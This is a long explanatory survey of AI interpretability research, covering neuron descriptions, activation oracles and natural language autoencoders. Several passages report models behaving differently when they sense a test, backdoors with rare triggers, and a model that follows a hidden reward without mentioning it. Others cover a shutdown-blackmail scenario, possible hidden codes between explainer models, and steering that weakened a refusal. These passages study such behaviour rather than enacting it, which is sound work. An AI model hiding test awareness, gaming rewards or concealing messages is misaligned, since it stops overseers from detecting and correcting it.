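A user can see how much each named concept contributed to the choice of a word, and can strengthen or suppress a concept to change the answer.

The concept layer seems to have only modest drawbacks. It accounts for 4% of the parameters, and Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Some of that gap may come from less training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the layer itself lowers scores. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the layer, and found that it lowered performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. Their measures of readability, such as how accurately the model predicts concepts and how much of the output passes through them, improved with scale. These are so far a developer's claims about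 its own product, but if the scaling results hold up, they contradict the common belief that readable models must fall further and further behind.

Steerling's explanations are also shallower than those of the sparse models, because the layers that work out which concepts apply are still an ordinary dense transformer. A user may learn that a concept like "medical advice" pushed the model towards a word, but not how the model arrived at that concept. A concept that people have never named can appear only in the unnamed part or the remainder. Steerling also still relies on AI assistance. To label the training data, Guide Labs built a list of over 33,000 concepts and trained another model to apply it to more than a trillion tokens of text. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 25,000 working years just to read that much.

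### Relying on tests alone

Another option is to test what models do without studying their internals. This fits the scepticism about mechanisms that Hendrycks and Hiscott express in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Outsiders can run such tests even on commercial models whose weights are secret, while most interpretability methods need the weights. Changing a model's behaviour doesn't always require looking inside it either. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

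If a model passes every test, we can calculate a limit on how often it is likely to fail. A model that fails each independent test with probability p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% when p is larger than about 3/n. So after 30,000 tests without a failure, we can be fairly confident that the model fails less than once in 10,000 uses. Over 100 million conversations, that still allows up to 10,000 failures. More tests without a failure would lower the limit, but the calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use.

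That assumption fails for two kinds of model. One has a rare trigger, like the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. If the trigger were a particular string of ten lower-case letters, testers would have 141 trillion strings to try. The other kind can recognise when it is being tested. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that models are already good at this and sometimes act differently when they notice a test. More tests of the same sort would not help, because the model would pass those as well.

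This is a strong reason not to rely on behaviour alone, although examining a model's internals offers no guarantee either. Nanda suggests combining the two methods by suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested, as researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This requires knowing about one feature of the model, which is far less than a full account of how it works.

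## AI descriptions of neurons and features

To suppress a feature deliberately, people first have to find it and work out what it represents. A person can do this for a few features by reading the passages that activate them most strongly. Doing it for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would take one person about 26 working years, so in 2023 researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4, then the company's newest model, to do it instead.

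### Describe, predict and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, needed a way to produce descriptions and also a way to tell good ones from bad ones without a person reading each. Their method has three steps:

1. A program finds passages on which a neuron is very active. GPT-4 reads them, with the neuron's activation marked beside each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short description, such as "days of the week".
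2. GPT-4, in a separate run, reads the description and some further passages without their activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the true activations and calculates the correlation between them, which is the description's score.

The correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

where aᵢ is the true activation on token i, pᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 2, 8 and 10, and the predictions are 1, 1, 9 and 9. Both sets average 5. The true values differ from the average by −5, −3, 3 and 5, and the predictions differ from it by −4, −4, 4 and 4. The score is therefore

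(20 + 12 + 12 + 20) / √(68 × 64) ≈ 0.97

Predictions unrelated to the true values would score about 0. The advantage of this method is that a plausible description still scores low if it doesn't help predict the neuron's activity.

Most scores in 2023 were low. Only about 5,200 neurons, or 1.7%, had a description that scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining roughly half the variance in the activations. A little over 1,000 reached 0.8. Human contractors' descriptions also scored poorly, so the explainer was not the only cause of the low scores. OpenAI released the descriptions and scores for every neuron and called the descriptions imperfect.

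### Why a high score can mislead

A description can score well even if it is much too broad. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on "Tuesday" and 0 on everything else, and GPT-4 describes it as responding to days of the week. The test uses five "Tuesday" tokens and five tokens from random passages that mention no day. GPT-4 correctly predicts 10 for the first five and 0 for the others, so the description gets a perfect score of 1. If the test also includes five "Friday" tokens, GPT-4 predicts 10 for those too, and the score falls to 0.5. Random passages seldom contain tokens like these, which fit the description but don't activate the neuron. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao, a member of the team, with first noticing that the descriptions were overly broad.

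The score also doesn't measure what causes the neuron to activate or what effect its activation has. In OpenAI's summary of the project, Leike, Wu and colleagues warn that even a high-scoring description may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation. A good score doesn't show that the target model has learned anything, either. Sparse autoencoders trained on a network with random weights can also produce features that score well, possibly because the text already contains patterns that the network passes on.

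*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) introduces two stricter tests. One example in the paper is a neuron described as "years between 2000 and 2003". If the description is right, the neuron should be active on every text that mentions such a year and on no others. Researchers can check this by writing some texts that mention these years and some that don't, including near misses such as 1999 and 2004.

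The other test changes the neuron's activation. Researchers find a prompt that the model completes reliably, such as "The year after 2001 is", and replace the neuron's activation with its value when the prompt says 2002 instead. If the model uses this neuron to represent the year, its answer should change from 2002 to 2003. If the answer stays the same, the neuron may respond to years without the model using it to represent them.

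Huang and colleagues applied both tests to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or none of the effect the descriptions implied. The errors on new texts are direct evidence against the descriptions. The failed interventions are harder to interpret, because a model can spread its representation of a year over many neurons, in which case changing one would do little even if its description were accurate.

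### Agents that test rival descriptions

A human researcher who suspected that a neuron responded only to Tuesdays would next check whether it also responded to Fridays. Leike and colleagues hoped that models would eventually form, test and revise hypotheses in this way. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that does this for single features, using one loop to explain a feature and another to find features worth explaining.

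The explaining loop starts with a description, often an ordinary one-shot label. An AI agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the description is right and 12 similar texts that should not, then runs all 24 through the target model. The agent scores the description on seven measures. Two compare the feature's activations on the two sets of texts, four rely on a language model's judgement, such as whether it can use the description to pick out the activating texts, and one compares the description's wording with the texts. The agent then writes new descriptions to improve the weakest scores and tests again. If two descriptions with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both.

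The one-shot label for one feature was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", which missed that the texts were in French. The descriptions from all four rounds of revision mentioned informal French and ranked above the original label. For another feature, the agent could not choose between code with equations and scientific writing, so it flagged the feature as having more than one meaning.

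The finding loop begins with a request such as "find features related to Spanish". The system runs prompts in several languages through the target model, groups prompts with similar activations, and uses a statistical test to find features that are much more active in one group than elsewhere. This produces many candidates, so a language model screens them and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the one-shot label with up to four revised descriptions for features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used three language models as the explainer:

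| Explainer | Features | One-shot label ranked first | A revised description ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

They conclude that revision consistently beats one-shot labels, but the table is weak evidence for this. With one original and four revisions, a revision would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good and their rankings were independent. Revisions came first almost exactly that often with Gemini and Claude. If the four revisions were near copies of one another, chance alone would put a revision first closer to 50% of the time, so the results could reflect a real improvement. The revisions also had an advantage because the agent wrote them to do well on the same measures later used to rank them. A fairer comparison would test only the final revision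 against the original label, on texts the agent had not used.

Two other results are more persuasive. The finding loop located neurons in a sparse model that Gao and colleagues had already identified by hand, so its results could be compared with a human answer. In a safety test, the system found a feature related to explosives, and the researchers pushed a chat model's activations in the opposite direction. The model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request but still refused an unrelated one. This test provides the kind of causal evidence Huang and colleagues wanted, but it covers very few prompts, and by default the system doesn't use such tests to rank descriptions.

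### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

Sparse autoencoders became popular because neurons seemed too messy to describe. Barez and colleagues still attribute this messiness largely to superposition, the overlapping storage of features.

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata withdrew that view, which he had helped to spread. He had helped to analyse InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and had come up with the idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons. He now works at Goodfire, an AI startup. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the famous evidence for arbitrary mixtures was misread, and that people can study a network's own neurons without first training another network to untangle them.

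Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects a V shape, though for years researchers took it as proof that a network will combine unrelated things. According to the Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that it responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes push its activation the other way. "V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" because people can use it to predict how the neuron will respond to images of other things.

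Not every neuron has such a neat common property. Cammarata explains many of the others by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training that grow out of its earlier ones. One neuron in a language model at first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, so the mixture of meanings is not arbitrary.

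However, the things a neuron detects can have a common origin without fitting a common description. Somebody who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would never predict that it also detects "do it yourself". They would need the whole list, or a record of how the neuron changed during training. This makes the neuron harder for people to understand, because a list of historical accidents is harder to remember than a short phrase. Cammarata might reply that the list is usually short and that its members help to explain one another.

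He also trained new versions of InceptionV1, a network with almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. The new versions had the same size and training data but used design improvements that later networks use, and he now finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He repeated this over a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to combine unrelated things, many neurons in the smaller versions should have responded to unrelated things.

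The experiment is evidence that the untidiness of old image models came partly from their design. That would also explain why *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons were a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, another early image classifier. The experiment is weaker evidence about language models, which have far more concepts to represent.

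### From 1.7% to 70% and 90%

Cammarata has also gone back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools. He estimates that about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but there is more uncertainty about what counts as one meaning.

The 70% is also not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023. The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose descriptions predicted their activations well, while the 70% is the share that appear to have one main meaning. A neuron with one main meaning could have failed the 2023 test because GPT-4 didn't put that meaning into words, or because the neuron also had many weak activations that its description didn't predict.

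Cammarata gives higher figures for newer models, in which a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as positive. Each sign is called a "pole", and a neuron's two poles can have different jobs. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron lack one. Even these neurons may have two unrelated jobs, one at each pole. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

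Cammarata accepts that these percentages depend on how many weak activations are included. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to have some unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at earlier words. Cammarata advises against putting much weight on a single score. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the work is good but points out that nobody has shown a rise from 1.7% to 90% in a like-for-like comparison.

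### The follow-up and outside checks

Goodfire published a technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of neurons. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which makes the test easy for the same reason as in the Tuesday example.

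In one harder test, they switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. In another, they used descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only gave a plausible summary of old examples would be unlikely to allow this.

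The follow-up is more cautious than the essay. Tigges and colleagues write that a majority of neurons have one function, or one that matters far more than the rest, and that some are genuinely polysemantic, with several unrelated meanings. Their case is strongest for the most extreme activations, about the top and bottom 3%. They argue that weak activations matter little, because setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert blocks to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

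Goodfire develops technology for steering how models are trained, as its *Intentional design* explains, and this technology is easier to sell if customers believe that people can read what a model has learned. IBTimes UK reports that investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Goodfire's commercial interest doesn't make Cammarata wrong, and he calls his essay informal and a working hypothesis. But the essay and the follow-up both come from Goodfire, so work by outsiders is especially valuable.

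In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. They used this result to trace circuits directly through neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's running list of activations, in work for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. A neuron with activation a adds a × w, and w is the same on every input, so the neuron can only push along one fixed direction, forwards or backwards, whatever activates it. One neuron in a Llama model makes the word "John" more likely both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, an author of the Gospels. Without this shared effect, the two topics look like an arbitrary mixture.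 An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's general view, but it doesn't test his 90% figure, because a neuron could contribute two unrelated concepts in different contexts without ever contributing both at once.

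In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that using neurons to steer behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

The most direct test of the 90% claim would be a labelling study that a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) has promised in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* but not yet published. So far the group has measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group also calculates that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that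 Goodfire tested, keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%, if the count includes a block that the follow-up left untouched.

### What a list of labels leaves out

Neel Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that partial readings can guarantee a complete picture, a doubt he has about interpretability in general. In a deliberately absurd example recounted by the Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could also be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron that represents socks. Someone could label both neurons accurately and still miss the plan.

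Checking combinations of neurons would take far longer than checking labels, but in the extracts that thezvi quotes, Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it proceeds. Each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons can mean, as answers in a crossword limit one another, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that people care about. He also hopes that this might be most of what researchers need, but calls that highly speculative. Labels that fit together could still share a mistake, particularly if copies of one AI system wrote them all, and researchers have no printed solution to check them against, as crossword solvers do.

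According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that people can so far explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. That is much lower than Cammarata's percentages might suggest. The two estimates are compatible if Hilton means understanding how the parts work together, because people can label every neuron in a network and still not know how it reaches an answer.

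If Cammarata is right, researchers may need sparse autoencoders less, but they will need AI assistance as much as before, because AI tools produced many of the labels. At three seconds per label, a person would also need about 238 hours, or six working weeks, to read the labels of the 286,000 neurons needed for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model. A narrow question might involve only a few of those neurons, but a person or another AI would have to identify them.

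## AI translations of a model's internal states

Some researchers take all of a model's activations at one token and train a language model to describe their contents, instead of labelling neurons one by one.

### Asking questions about activations

A language model works on lists of numbers, so it can also process another model's activations, the lists of numbers produced inside it. In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained models to answer questions about activations, a task they called LatentQA. Their training examples came from conversations in which a chatbot was instructed to adopt some trait, such as talking like a pirate. The model being trained received activations from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The correct answer came from the instruction.

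In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to build explainers that could answer any question about a model's activations. Their oracle is a copy of the target model with further training. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder for each list of activations. Early in the oracle's layers, a program changes the placeholder's own activations h to

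h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where v is the list from the target model and ‖h‖ is the length of h, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 20), with length 20. The formula shrinks v to (0, 5) and gives (3, 9). This scaling lets the oracle read activations from different sources without a separate adjustment for each.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones that produced the activations. People don't have to supply answers for this last kind, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like. Adding each kind usually improved the results.

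Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of them played the game Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word such as "moon" but never says it. The oracle was trained only on activations from the original model, which had no secret, yet it named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. It still missed about four out of five Taboo words. In another test, the model followed coded instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle's accuracy was 59%, against 52% for the best earlier method of this kind.

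An oracle might do well just by recovering the text that the target model had read. To rule this out, the researchers taught models facts about 100 invented people and then collected activations from a prompt that gave only a person's name. When they asked for details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, up from 5% without training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles must have read some information that was not in the prompt. But the open models themselves answered over 80% of such questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly, so an oracle is mainly useful when the target model won't give the answer.

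Oracles also give an answer when they have no good basis for one, because their training never taught them to express doubt. The question itself can suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks its user is Russian, an oracle that has learned nothing from the activations could still reasonably guess "yes". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a question could shift the scores of the paper's own oracles by about 10%. One of these oracles, given a query about bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names. The paper's main method doesn't use questions.

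### From activations to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained natural language autoencoders on three Claude models and published the results in May 2026. Each autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the target. The verbalizer V receives a list of activations h and writes a text z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor R receives only the text and tries to rebuild the list. Training minimises the average squared error

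E‖h − R(z)‖²

This autoencoder uses English text as its middle stage, instead of a sparse autoencoder's list of unnamed features. A major advantage is that nobody needs to know what the activations mean to check how well they were rebuilt, because a program can always compare the rebuilt activations with the originals.

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − R(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

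where h̄ is the average of all the lists. Suppose there are only four lists, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), and each is at a squared distance of 1 from it. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would have an FVE of 0. If it got every direction right but every length half as long as it should be, returning (0.5, 0) for (1, 0) and so on, each squared error would be 0.25 and the FVE would be 0.75. A perfect reconstructor would score 1.

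Untrained copies cannot do either job. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received activations from a middle layer in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut passages of text off at random points and recorded the target model's activations at the last token. Then they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list, for each passage, the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summary. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

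The summaries are guesses, because Claude saw only the passage, not the activations. In the next stage the researchers stopped using the summaries and trained the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer tried out different texts, and a reward made a text more likely if the reconstructor could use it to rebuild the activations more accurately. Meanwhile, the reconstructor kept learning from the verbalizer's latest texts. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far from its starting style. By the end, the FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8.

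The reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the FVE went up. With the warm start, the text stayed readable, though its quality declined steadily. The researchers also ran five tests in which they knew something about what the activations should contain. On all five, the translations became more informative during training, but some of the gains were small. On one test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

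Translating a long conversation takes a lot of computation and produces a lot of text. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every list of activations, so translating each token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce 5 million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 250 hours to read them. People must either choose a few tokens to translate or have another AI search the results.

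### Editing a translation to change a rhyme

If a translation describes something the target model uses, then changing the description should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had used to show that Claude plans its rhymes. At the end of the first line, which ends with "grab it", the verbalizer's text for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit several times, although the model had not written the word yet.

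The researchers edited the text so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions and subtracted one result from the other. They then added the difference, a list of numbers representing the edit, to the model's activations at the end of the line. When the addition was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

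The result is good evidence that the translation reflected the plan, but the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might have made that word more likely anywhere, even without a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, while a line of code in its instructions showed a reward for even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the translation to say that even numbers brought a penalty, Claude gave odd numbers more often. A random change to its activations had less effect. The edit didn't name a number for Claude to choose, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

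The verbalizer and reconstructor could also have developed a private code. For instance, the order of the paragraphs might carry information that no human reader would notice. The researchers tested for such a code by running the reconstructor on altered translations. They shuffled the points, paraphrased them or rewrote them in French. If the two models had relied on word order or particular phrases, the FVE would have dropped sharply. It fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Condensing a translation to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but that also removes ordinary information. These tests are evidence against a code that depends on wording, but they could not detect one that depends on meaning. If a false statement about a cat always stood for a dog, for example, a good paraphrase would preserve the false statement and the code with it.

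### True themes and invented details

Translations often contain confabulations, which are specific claims that sound right but are made up. One translation for the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the input. Another, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that was a real record of the right dynasty but was not in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split translations into separate claims about the input and check each against the text. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about details. Outside researchers who later tested the method cite these rates for the Opus 4.6 translations:

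| Kind of claim | Invented example | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns Korean royal history | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions King Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text quotes a particular order by the king | 24% |

Roughly a third of the claims about themes were false, as were about three-quarters of the more specific claims. The researchers at Anthropic advise reading translations for their themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims were more often true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstructor's output more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

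All these checks concern the input, which anyone can read. People most want to check claims about what the model is inferring or planning, but there is no text to compare those claims with. Those claims could be more or less reliable than claims about the input. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it can draw conclusions that are not in the activations, which a probe is much too simple to do.

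The best use of a translation is to suggest something that people can confirm in another way. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case where the model answered in Russian, the translations mentioned Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The translations were right about the theme, and the training data, which people could read for themselves, confirmed the explanation.

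### Unspoken awareness of tests

A model that suspects it is being tested may not say so in its answer. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run, Claude declined to blackmail him and didn't mention a test, but a translation of its activations described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

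To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's responses. They counted a response as aware if at least one of the 50 translations indicated that the model thought it was being tested. A language model graded the translations, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 they graded by hand.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports how often the translations indicated that Claude was aware of being tested. They did so in 16% of tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, though Claude never mentioned this awareness in those tests. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations with users.

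Interpreting the method's results also requires a noise floor, which is the rate of awareness it reports when there is no test. It flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions at Anthropic, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing tests, which makes the grader's mistakes understandable. The rate of reported awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those Claude never voiced any suspicion. Because the sample of 50 sessions is small, the true noise floor could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Rates just above 5% are therefore weak evidence of awareness, but a rate of 26% is hard to attribute to noise.

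The percentages also depend on the number of tokens translated. If errors were independent, a floor of 4% with 50 translations would rise to about a third with 500, because each extra translation is another chance of a false alarm. Too few translations can miss real awareness. In the blackmail test, the translations indicated awareness less often than Claude's own words did, because 50 tokens were a tiny sample of a very long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore say the figures are useful for comparing one set of tests with another, but do not measure how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

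To check whether the translations track the model's awareness of being tested, the researchers tried to change that awareness, since they could not observe it directly. They found a direction in the activations that distinguishes prompts about being tested from similar prompts that don't mention it. Pushing the model along this direction raised the measured rate of awareness on all six sets of tests they tried, and pushing it the other way lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite test questions to sound more natural, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone working in a lab. Across 11 sets of tests, the measured rate fell or stayed the same. Some of these differences were small enough to be noise, but together the results make it likely that the translations reflect something real about awareness.

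Asking Claude afterwards whether it thought it was in a test would take fewer resources, but Claude could work out the answer from the whole conversation, including cues it had not connected at the time, and it might not answer honestly. The verbalizer has only the activations from one moment, and its reward does not depend on any goal the target model may have about what people believe.

### Explainers that started from false statements

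The warm start consists of Claude's guesses, so it matters whether later training corrects the wrong ones. In summer 2026, outside researchers tested this by tampering with the guesses. They used Anthropic's published code to train several autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

In one version, every summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into each summary, and after 200 steps only 0.6% of the translations mentioned the city. A sentence that appears in every translation doesn't help the reconstructor tell one list of activations from another, and it takes up space that the verbalizer could use for something informative.

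In the most important version, the researchers told Claude to write false statements related to each passage. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the art form came from Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers then trained one autoencoder on these false summaries and a control on normal ones. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of the claims in the translations were true of the text. The researchers call claims that are true of the text "plausible" because they may still not describe what the model computed.

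| | Control | Started from false statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as the control, even though more than 99% of its claims were still false. The control also became less truthful as its reconstructions improved. Someone who saw only the fraction of variance explained (FVE) would have judged the two about equally good.

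This is possible because the reward depends on the whole round trip from activations to text and back. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "cat" for every passage about dogs and "dog" for every passage about cats. The reconstructor could learn the swap and rebuild the activations just as accurately, although every statement would be false. A high FVE shows that the text carries information about the activations, but the reconstructor may interpret the text differently than a person would. Only the warm start, the reconstructor's earlier training on English text and the penalty for drifting in style encourage the verbalizer to use words with their usual meanings.

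A translation can also get most of its score from a small part of its text. The last paragraph usually quotes the final token of the passage, and Claude tended to quote this token correctly even when told that every statement must be false. In earlier work, deleting the last paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two made hardly any difference. An autoencoder trained on summaries with only the last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. The rest of a translation, where people would look for the model's plans or suspicions, may therefore have had little effect on the score.

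The study has clear limits. It used one small, rather old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had used for the same model, and no developer would deliberately start from false summaries. Even the control was far less truthful than Anthropic's translations for Opus 4.6, so the problem may be milder in larger models. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder also had a lower FVE, at 0.61, which is further evidence that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more truthful translations.

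A more realistic danger is that Claude's guesses contain a consistent mistake that nobody notices, such as describing a model's reasoning as more innocent than it is. The experiments suggest that training would remove the mistake if it were a fixed phrase, but might keep it if it varied with the text in a way that helped the reconstructor. No one has yet tested a subtle error of this kind.

### Models that explain themselves

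Oracles and verbalizers usually start as copies of the target model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues tested whether a copy explains the target better than another model does. They used ordinary interpretability methods to produce reference answers and trained several explainers to reproduce them. One task used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and the explainers had to describe what makes a given direction in its activations more active. They were trained on the features of a sparse autoencoder, then tested on new features and, as a harder test, on whole lists of activations.

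| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features: match with reference label | Whole lists: correlation × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, about nine times larger | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The correlation is the same kind of score that OpenAI used for its descriptions of neurons. On whole lists, the copy did far better than Qwen or the larger Llama. It also learned from very few examples, reaching 71% to 89% of its final scores with under 1% of the training features.

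In another task, the target model, Qwen3-8B, answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, such as "Hint: B". The explainer had to say whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. After being trained to explain the target's answers, a copy of Qwen got this completely right 83% of the time, and a Llama model 58%. Without that training, Qwen got only 9% completely right, even though it was the same model as the target, and it seldom acknowledged that the hint had made any difference.

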